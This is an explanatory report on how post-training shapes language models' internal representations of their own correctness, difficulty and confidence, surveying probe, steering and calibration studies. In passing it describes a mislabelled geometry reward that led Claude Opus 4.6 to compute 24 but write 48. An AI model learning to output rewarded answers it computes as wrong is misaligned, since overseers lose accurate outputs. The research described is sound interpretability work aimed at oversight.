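# How post-training shapes a language model's internal representations of its own task performance

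## What would it mean for a language model to represent its own performance?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. Some of this internal activity carries information about how the model's own attempt at a task will go, is going or went, and this report calls such activity a performance signal. Developers train language models further to turn them into assistants, and it is not obvious how much of the signal this later training creates.

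Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example of a performance signal in *Inside-Out*. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. It never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The researchers had also trained a small classifier on other questions to judge from the model's internal activations whether an answer was right. That classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465, and gave "BMW" 0.024. Because even the top score was below 0.5, the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves. Still, an overseer with access to the classifier's scores would have had reason to distrust the answer "BMW" without looking up the bus.

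The Gemma model in this example had already finished its training as an assistant, so the example cannot show which part of that training, if any, put the information there.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of text, before any training as an assistant, so it continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model writes George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and, some lines later, a convention on plant varieties. The output contains the answer, but next-token training doesn't train the model to stop after giving it.

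Post-training means all training after next-token pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. If the model is trained on the question about 2006 and a one-sentence reply, it becomes more likely to produce each token of that reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements instead of examples. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a halting right one, both methods favor the fluent answer.

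In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing the final number of a mathematics solution with the known result, or by running the model's code against tests. Developers combine these stages freely and can repeat them. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again.

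Post-training also introduces the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. When a user types "What is 17 times 6?", the model receives a token that opens the user's turn, the question, a token that closes the turn, and a token that opens the assistant's turn. At that last token, the model has processed the whole question but hasn't written anything, so it is a convenient place to measure the model's internal representations.

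### Reading activations and changing them

An activation is the vector of numbers, often several thousand, that a model computes at a given layer and token. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. To build one for correctness, a researcher might run a model on 2,000 arithmetic problems, save the activation *h* at the end of each answer, label each answer right or wrong, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h + b* is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researcher would then test the probe on problems not used for fitting.

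A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't represent the property being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, recommends comparing the probe with a control. The control is the same kind of probe trained on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy is subtracted from that of the real probe. The survey also recommends simple probes, since a powerful one may compute the property itself from information that the model never combined.

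Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones 0.5 and 0.2. It correctly orders five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Gekhman and colleagues use a closely related count within a single question. For the question about the bus, they had two correct answers ("Volvo" also counted) and four wrong ones. The classifier ordered all eight pairs correctly, while ranking the answers by the model's own probability of writing them got three right.

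*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions when the right and wrong answers it compares come from different questions. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question prevents this.

Calibration is a different property, which measures how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Halving every score from a well-calibrated probe makes it poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

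Probes only observe a model's activations, while steering and ablation change them to see whether behaviour changes. Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction, often the difference between two averages, and *α* sets the strength. The standard illustration in Barez and colleagues is refusal. They take the average activation on requests the model refuses, subtract the average on requests it complies with, and add the result while the model processes a new request, which makes refusal more likely. Ablation replaces *h* with *h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w*, which removes only the part of *h* that lies along the direction *w*. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used ablation to test whether a model depends on what a probe finds. To study performance, a researcher could steer an activation towards "failing" halfway through a correct proof and see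 whether the model starts to recheck its steps.

### Forecasts, running estimates, verdicts and reactions

Performance signals differ in when they occur and in what they could be about. A forecast comes before the answer. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for locally run models, notes that a forecast can draw only on the question and on whatever the model has stored about such questions. A good forecast may amount to little more than recognising that a problem is hard.

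A running estimate of success changes during the attempt. For example, a dropped minus sign can make a promising mathematical solution likely to fail. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measures this estimate partway through written-out mathematical reasoning. In reinforcement learning theory, the change in expected success from one step to the next is called the temporal-difference error.

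A verdict is an assessment of an answer that has already been written. The classifier in the bus case measured a verdict, because the researchers fed each candidate answer to the model before recording the activation. A verdict can draw on more information than a forecast, so a high score for one is weak evidence about the other.

Reactions are harder to identify. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an internal feature related to frustration that was active when the model got stuck on a difficult integral. (A feature is one of many directions that an automatic method extracts from activations; people name it after the texts on which it is most active.) The name does not establish that the model felt anything. A reaction also differs from a verdict, since a model can get stuck, activate such a feature and then solve the problem. Probes need labelled examples, and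 labelled examples of reactions are scarce. The J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say later, does not need them.

### Decodable, used, reportable

The classifier in the bus case shows that information about correctness could be decoded from the activations. The claims that the model uses this information and that it can report it each need their own evidence, though people often infer both from decodability alone.

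A probe can decode a value from a network even when the network doesn't use that value to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a network small enough to work out by hand, which adds three numbers. One internal unit computes the sum of the first two inputs, another computes the sum of all three, and the last copies the third input. The output depends only on the second unit. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit always recovers the sum of the first two inputs exactly, but overwriting that unit with 100 leaves the output at 9.

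A probe of a language model can also depend on features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truth probe in an instruction-tuned Gemma model into finer features. Removing features that mattered to the probe but little to the output shifted the probe's reading a good deal and the model's answers only slightly. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain activations changed the count, although probes recovered little from them.

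Interventions are better evidence that a model uses the information, but their results can be ambiguous. Ablation may change nothing because the network relied on a second copy of the information elsewhere. When steering does change behaviour, the added vector may have disturbed several things at once, which makes the cause hard to identify.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a model to represent something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The third criterion is meant to help explain failures. For example, if a model stops checking a flawed proof because it internally represents the proof as correct, that misrepresentation explains why it stopped. *Representation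 in large language models* (2025) keeps similar versions of the first two criteria but drops the third, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Whether or not the definition requires it, the possibility of error seems worth considering for performance signals, because an overseer will care most about the cases where the signal is wrong.

Neither account requires a system to be able to report what it represents. A thermostat's metal strip carries information about the temperature and switches the heating on without reporting anything. In the bus case, the model's report was less accurate than the signal a classifier could decode. When prompted to judge whether "BMW" was a correct answer, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 0.941, while the classifier gave the answer a 0.024 probability of being correct. Even an accurate report may not draw on an internal signal of this kind.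 A model may write "I could be wrong about this" because assistants in its training examples wrote such sentences, or because it has reread its own solution and spotted the mistake as any reader would. To show that a report draws on an internal signal, a researcher has to change the signal and find that the report changes with it.

### What the reward touches

The mechanics of training give less reason than one might expect to think that a model trained on success and failure ends up with a record of both.

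Verma works through a small case. A model attempts one mathematics question four times, and a program scores the attempts 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Subtracting it and dividing by the spread, also 0.5, gives each right attempt an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the right attempts become more likely and those of the wrong ones less so. By the time the score exists, the model has finished writing. The number goes into the weight update and normally never appears in any text the model processes. (An agent that runs tests on its own code does see the results, but as part of the task.)

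Some algorithms do predict reward. Proximal policy optimization, which much early RLHF relied on, trains a critic to estimate how well the model is likely to do. In Verma's account, the critic is a second network, so the estimate is made outside the language model. Group relative policy optimization, the newer method in the example above, has no critic and uses the average reward of the four attempts instead.

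A reward can still leave a trace in the model. Anthropic describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24 but whose label mistakenly rewarded 48. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 and wrote 48. The researchers attributed the wrong number to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model processed the problem. The reward had left the model with a habit of producing that number, which is different from a record of having scored well or badly.

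However, training would still strengthen error detection indirectly, even though the model never sees a score. A model that detects a failing attempt can backtrack and correct it, which leads to a higher score.

### Three candidate causes

If performance signals differ between base and post-trained models, reward is one possible cause. It could act through the indirect route just described, or because the model learns to predict what will score well.

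Another is the chat format. Ordinary documents mix many voices, and a base model has no consistent way to mark which words are its own. The chat template adds markers that do this, and it provides a fixed position before each answer where information about the task can collect. On this view, the markers and the training that gives them meaning organise information that was already in the base model.

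The remaining candidate for the source of a model's performance signals is imitation of human commentary. People write "that can't be right", post code that fails to compile and complain about it, and correct one another's sums. A network can predict such text more easily if it represents when an attempt has gone wrong. Its performance signals would then come from applying to its own output what it learned from human commentary.

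| Candidate cause | Base model | SFT | RLHF and DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Weak signals, or none specific to its own attempts | Little change | Growth; signals follow what raters approve | Growth; signals follow what the checker accepts |
| Chat format | Weak in plain text, stronger when the prompt resembles a dialogue | Most of the change, as the template arrives | Little further change | Little further change |
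| Human commentary | Already present, for other writers' mistakes too | Growth if the examples include self-correction | Growth if raters favour such remarks | Existing signals sharpen; few new ones |

The mislabelled geometry problem could help distinguish two of these. A signal learned from reward should favour 48, the rewarded answer, while one learned from human commentary should mark 48 as an error, as a person following the arithmetic would. If the signal depends on the chat format, removing the format's markers from a post-trained model's prompt should weaken it, but that dependence doesn't tell us which number the signal would favour.

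These distinctions are less clear in real training pipelines. Supervised fine-tuning often uses only responses that passed a check, so information about success enters training before any reinforcement learning begins. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant also mixes the effects of changes to the template, the examples and the reward. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes models that stopped after supervised fine-tuning, which at least separates that stage from the later ones.

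Even with the stages separated, a signal that looks new may be an old one that has moved. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction representing a feature, so that methods for comparing models wrongly classify the moved feature as new. Fitting a probe to a base model and then applying it to the post-trained version tests whether the signal has stayed where it was. A researcher has to fit a new probe to each model to find out whether the information exists in both.

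## Do base models already carry signs of their own errors?

Experiments since 2022 suggest that base models do carry signs of their own errors. Some measured whether a model represents a statement as true, and others measured whether it carries information about its own chances of success. A model can do one without the other. For example, it could represent "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, without any internal activity that predicts how often it will name the right capital when asked.

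### Asking base models about their own answers

Many later studies build on the experiments in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. In one experiment, a model answered a question, and the researchers put the question and its answer into a new prompt that ended with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They took the probability of "(A)" as the model's confidence in the answer and called it P(True).

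P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% with no worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The examples improved AUROC less, which suggests that the model already had the information separating right answers from wrong ones, and that the examples mainly helped it express that information as a probability.

Kadavath and colleagues classed P(True) as a question about the world, because an answer is correct or incorrect whoever gave it. Their base models had no explicit way to tell their own tokens from those someone else supplied. Still, models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. This needn't involve self-knowledge, since a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rated plausible enough to write.

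P(IK), short for "I know", is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the network, and trained it to predict from the question alone what share of the answers would be correct. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

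One test of whether P(IK) reflected more than a question's general difficulty used two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data and the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions it alone got right and 0.408 on those that only model B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own successes and 0.409 on model A's. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but the gaps are small, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of its accuracy. The training also updated the whole network, so the result shows that a base model can be fine-tuned to predict its own success fairly well. This is weaker evidence that base models carry signs of their own errors than finding the prediction there before fine-tuning.

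### Leaving the model unchanged

Later researchers usually fit a probe to a frozen model instead. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) implements P(IK) as a single linear layer on the activation at the last token and also tests a version that reads the activation right after the question. The position matters because, according to *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), the usable information about correctness is concentrated in the answer rather than in the question or the surrounding context.

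Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, fitted such probes to both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Once a model had answered, the probe predicted whether that model's own answer was right. The researchers first gave the probe the meanings of the model's main answer and 20 further samples, then added token probabilities, and finally added activations. The table gives the AUROC on two sets of factual questions.

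| Information given to the probe | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | PopQA, base | PopQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| Token probabilities added | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Activations added | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.965 |

With all three kinds of information, the base model comes close to the instruct model on TriviaQA and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU (0.797 against 0.807). However, the base model's activations add only 0.013 on TriviaQA and 0.003 on PopQA beyond what its sampled answers provide, while the instruct model's activations add 0.037 and 0.043. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the activations. I put more weight on differences within a column than between columns, because the two models gave different answers and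 so had different errors to detect.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) gives another reason not to overrate probes. It found that the confidence implied by a model's output detected false answers better than activation probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Steering along the probes' direction corrected none of the false answers in any of seven models. The probes' advantage was that they could flag a likely error before the model had written anything.

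### Neurons that predict false answers

One direct way to test whether a post-trained model inherited its error signals is to build a detector on that model and apply it to the base version. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward block. They searched six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families for neurons that were more active when a model hallucinated, meaning it gave a plausible but false answer.

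They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times over and kept those it got right every time or wrong every time, 1,000 of each. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the answer itself. For each neuron *j* and token *t*, the researchers computed its contribution to the layer's output:

*contribution = ‖hₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖ / ‖hₜ‖*

Here *hₜ* is the output of the feed-forward block and *hₜ⁽ʲ⁾* is the part that comes from neuron *j*. A logistic regression was then trained to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of correct responses and the filler words in both kinds of response. A penalty pushed most of its weights to zero. The neurons that kept positive weights, at most 35 in every 100,000, are the "H-Neurons".

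On TriviaQA, classifiers built on these neurons were right 70.1% to 83.6% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and usually on questions about things that don't exist, but Llama 3.1 8B's classifier was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, worse than with random neurons.

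The researchers then applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the six base models. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and cut the output at the first line break to keep the answers short. They reported AUROC because fine-tuning shifts the overall size of activations, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. Every base model scored above chance on all three question sets, and the Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning had also changed these neurons' weights less than average. On a scale from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), the neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

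This evidence concerns the model's own failures, measured while it writes the answer, and suggests that the signal predates post-training. However, questions that a model always gets right differ from those it always gets wrong, so the neurons may partly respond to obscure subject matter. Gao and colleagues also compared the base models' scores only with chance, which is a weak test because random neurons beat chance in the instruct models.

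It is also unclear whether the neurons detect errors. When Gao and colleagues amplified them in the instruct models, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. On that reading, the neurons predict false answers because they help produce them, without detecting that the answers are false.

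*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B. The detection result replicated, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on a set of questions from the web.

Which neurons were selected mattered less than the original study implied. Of the 22 neurons the method selected for Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. A penalty that favours few neurons tends to keep one from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers refitted the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained top-ranked. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. Even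 so, a classifier fitted to TriviaQA scored 0.868 on the biomedical questions, so the datasets share information that the neuron lists don't show.

Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. This is odd because the neurons supposedly drive false answers, so suppressing them might be expected to raise accuracy.

Cavus and colleagues tested no base models, but their results weaken the argument from unchanged weights. If the selected neurons are somewhat arbitrary representatives of a correlated group, we can infer little from their stability about how much fine-tuning changed the rest of the group. The results don't undermine the transfer scores, because a classifier can use any member of the group.

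### The truth of statements

Du and colleagues studied whether post-training changes how a model represents true and false statements, such as sentences that place a city in a country. They compared base, SFT-only and finished instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained four labelled examples, two true and two false, followed by a statement for the model to label. At the last token of the prompt, they computed a truthfulness vector:

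*t = mean(h | true statements) − mean(h | false statements)*

The dot product *h · t* then serves as a probe. For Llama, the vector was built from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On statements about cities, the instruct model's probe classified that model's activations with 94.65% accuracy, and the base model's probe classified the same activations with 95.91% accuracy. On all six sets, replacing the instruct model's probe with the base model's changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. The SFT-only model gave similar results.

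Adding or subtracting the base model's vector also steered the instruct model, flipping its labels about as effectively as the instruct model's own vector did.

The same paper also tested a refusal vector, built in a similar way from harmful and harmless requests. This vector failed to transfer, which makes the success with truth more informative. The instruct version of Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal vector cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's vector only cut it to 95%. Post-training had changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction.

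These experiments concern the truth of statements the researchers supplied, so they don't test whether a model represents its own chance of success. Even the link to truth is a little uncertain. Part of the vector may represent the next word, because at the last token of the prompt the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE".

### Confidence in meanings

Next-token training can also produce well-calibrated confidence as a by-product. Calibration is easy to measure when the answer is a single token, but a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples 50 answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

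More than 650 evaluations tested models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. Nearly all base models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, were well calibrated. Small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. The part of its loss that depends on how it splits probability between its most common answer and all the others is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces this to about 0.673. Pretraining minimises the loss, so it should remove this overconfidence if the correction is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this kind would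 lower its loss, but they assumed that pretraining finds the easy corrections.

To make the correction, a network has to adjust its probabilities from the first token of the answer, so it needs some information about which answers it is likely to give before it gives one. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems step by step. Their most common answer was usually right, but they gave it too little probability.

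This work indirectly concerns the model's own success. The theory requires the model to have information about what it will answer, but not to represent which answer is correct. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was 60% confident on every question and right on 60% of them would be perfectly calibrated.

### What post-training does to confidence

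The theory does not predict that a model will stay calibrated after training on a different objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and SFT versions were both better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO. The comparison covers only one model family, but it separates the SFT stage from the DPO stage.

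Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruct versions on MMLU. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the instruct models, and to 0.22 with the chat template added. Accuracy improved. The instruct models had gone through whole post-training pipelines, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase in calibration error came from human feedback. The base models were also well calibrated only on some measures of confidence. When the researchers asked them to write their confidence as a percentage, their average calibration error was about 0.39.

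A miscalibrated model can still hold the information it needs to be well calibrated. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was very poorly calibrated, but setting its sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This setting divides the model's token scores by 2.5 before they become probabilities, which makes the model less confident without changing which option it ranks highest. RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence while leaving much of the information behind it intact. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a single temperature could not fix.

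If post-training mostly rescales confidence, it may do so through neurons that control this scaling. Earlier work had identified "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which work somewhat like a temperature setting. They have large weights but barely affect the ranking of tokens. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model and found that the base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, with similar weights for the shared neurons. They concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they compared weights, not activations, so the same neurons could still contribute if post-training changes when they activate.

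## How do models represent difficulty and effort?

How hard a task is for people, how likely a particular model is to fail it, and how much work the model will do are separate quantities. For example, counting from 0 to 300 is easy for people and for most language models but takes hundreds of tokens, while the question about the Volvo B58 needs only a two-word answer, which Gemma usually gets wrong. A probe fitted to one of these quantities can easily pick up another, because hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more errors.

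### How hard people find a problem

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes to 60 open base, instruct and specialised models. They used problems with difficulty ratings from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the programming site Codeforces, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AMC and Codeforces ratings are based on human contestants' results, and the GSM8K ratings on other language models' results on a public leaderboard.

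The AMC ratings use item response theory, which estimates each problem's difficulty from which contestants solved it. The simplest version of the theory assumes that a contestant of ability *θ* solves a problem of difficulty *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), so a problem that strong contestants often miss gets a high *b*.

The researchers put 500 problems from each set into each model's chat template and recorded activations at the template tokens after the problem. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of difficulty matches the rated order and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best probes reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. The correlations rose slowly with model size. According to the researchers' fitted curve, making a model ten times larger closes about 10% of the remaining gap to 1 on AMC, 14% on Codeforces and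 under 5% on GSM8K.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. But the two kinds of difficulty ratings cover different problems. The school problems in GSM8K probably vary less in difficulty than the competition problems, which would make them harder to rank. The GSM8K ratings also don't measure how often the probed model itself would fail.

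The full results include matched base and instruct models. The table gives the rank correlation for five pairs.

| Model | AMC, base | AMC, instruct | Codeforces, base | Codeforces, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.624 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.847 | 0.561 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.630 | 0.616 |
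| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.592 | 0.720 |

On AMC, the base models do about as well as the instruct models, so pretraining seems to supply nearly all of this signal. It plausibly comes from human text, since competitions tend to put easier problems first and people discuss which ones they found hard. On Codeforces, the instruct model does better in four of the five pairs, by up to 0.16. Post-training may strengthen the representation of programming difficulty, or the base models may do worse because the probes read activations at chat-template tokens, which base models have had little training to use. The comparison also covers whole post-training pipelines, so it can't isolate the effect of any single stage.

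### Steering difficulty, and training on rewards

Lugoloobi and Russell also used the AMC probe's direction to steer Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. They tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems. Steering towards "easy" made the model's answers shorter, led it to write more Python code, and raised its accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty. Steering towards "hard" made its answers longer and mostly lowered its accuracy.

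One problem asks how many positive numbers there are if they sum to 96, their squares sum to 144 and their cubes sum to 216. Without steering, the model repeated the word "legitim" until it reached the length limit. When steered towards "easy", it wrote code and gave the correct answer, 64. (The three sums force every number to be 1.5.) So the direction affects the output, but steering may have improved accuracy by breaking such loops rather than by changing how the model assessed the problem. Steering with random directions of the same size would help test this.

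The researchers then trained the same model with RLVR on 8,890 MATH problems, saved a checkpoint after every step, and fitted new probes to each one. Accuracy on the 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67. The probes for human difficulty on AMC stayed about the same or improved, especially in the middle layers, but those for model-derived difficulty on GSM8K got worse in the early and middle layers, by as much as half.

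Accuracy and probe scores could both drift during training without being related, so the researchers removed the linear trend over training steps from each. Checkpoints with better AMC probe scores than their trend also tended to have better accuracy than its trend. For GSM8K, the relationship was negative and weaker.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies the signal for human-rated difficulty, which they consider stable, while model-derived ratings become misaligned as the model improves. I think the GSM8K result is weak evidence about how the trained model represents its own chance of success. The ratings came from other models and stayed fixed, so as the trained model learned to solve problems those models had missed, there was less reason to expect its activations to match the ratings. The experiment did not test how well activations predicted the model's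 own success at each step, which training on rewards seems most likely to improve. It also covered only one training run of a small model.

### How likely the model is to fail

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared how difficult AMC problems are for humans with how often a model solves them. The model's success rate on a problem was the share of its sampled answers that were correct. They sampled 50 answers per problem from each of two Qwen2.5-Math instruct models and five from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings.

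As before, linear probes read activations from the end of the prompt. The researchers compared them with two predictors that don't use the activations. One uses only the number of words in the problem. The other, TF-IDF, counts each word and gives more weight to rarer ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and each target.

| Target and predictor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
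|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

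TF-IDF predicts human difficulty quite well, so much of what the probes detect may be a problem's subject matter. A problem about logarithms is probably harder than one about sharing apples. Still, the probes beat TF-IDF by a clear margin on both targets.

The probes predict the model's own success less well, partly because the success rates are noisy. If a model solves a problem half the time, an estimate of its success rate from five samples has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 samples. Even so, the activations contain information about the model's failures that human difficulty doesn't capture. At every reasoning setting, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The correlation between this probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning to about 0.45 at high.

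Extended reasoning also seems to make success harder to predict, though the size of the effect depends on the test. The researchers let GPT-OSS answer by majority vote over five samples and measured how well probes predicted whether the vote would be right. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. About four fifths of that drop comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. At high effort, the model got two of them wrong. On 5,000 MATH problems, AUROC barely changed, from 0.848 to 0.855. AMC, with nearly 3,000 test problems, gives better evidence of a decline, from 0.793 to 0.691.

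Activations recorded before a longer attempt are less informative, perhaps because the attempt has more opportunities to go wrong and recover. The information could also still be there in a form that linear probes can't detect, but the evidence is mixed. At high reasoning, a small neural network scored 0.76 on the three-set average, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. On AMC success rates, however, the network's correlation was 0.11, while the linear probe's was 0.40.

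Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen2.5 7B with different amounts of post-training. On MATH, the AUROC for predicting a model's own success from the prompt was 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the instruct model, and 0.74 for a version trained by SFT on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.67, 0.78 and 0.64. So post-training can make success easier or harder to predict, although the errors to be predicted also differ between versions.

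### Using the forecast to save compute

A forecast of success can save compute by sending each problem to a cheap model that will probably solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with a 7B mathematics model, a distilled reasoning model, and GPT-OSS at its three settings. They fitted a probe to each of these five options and chose the option with the highest value of

*p − λc*

where *p* is the predicted chance of success, *c* is the expected cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *λ* sets how much cost matters.

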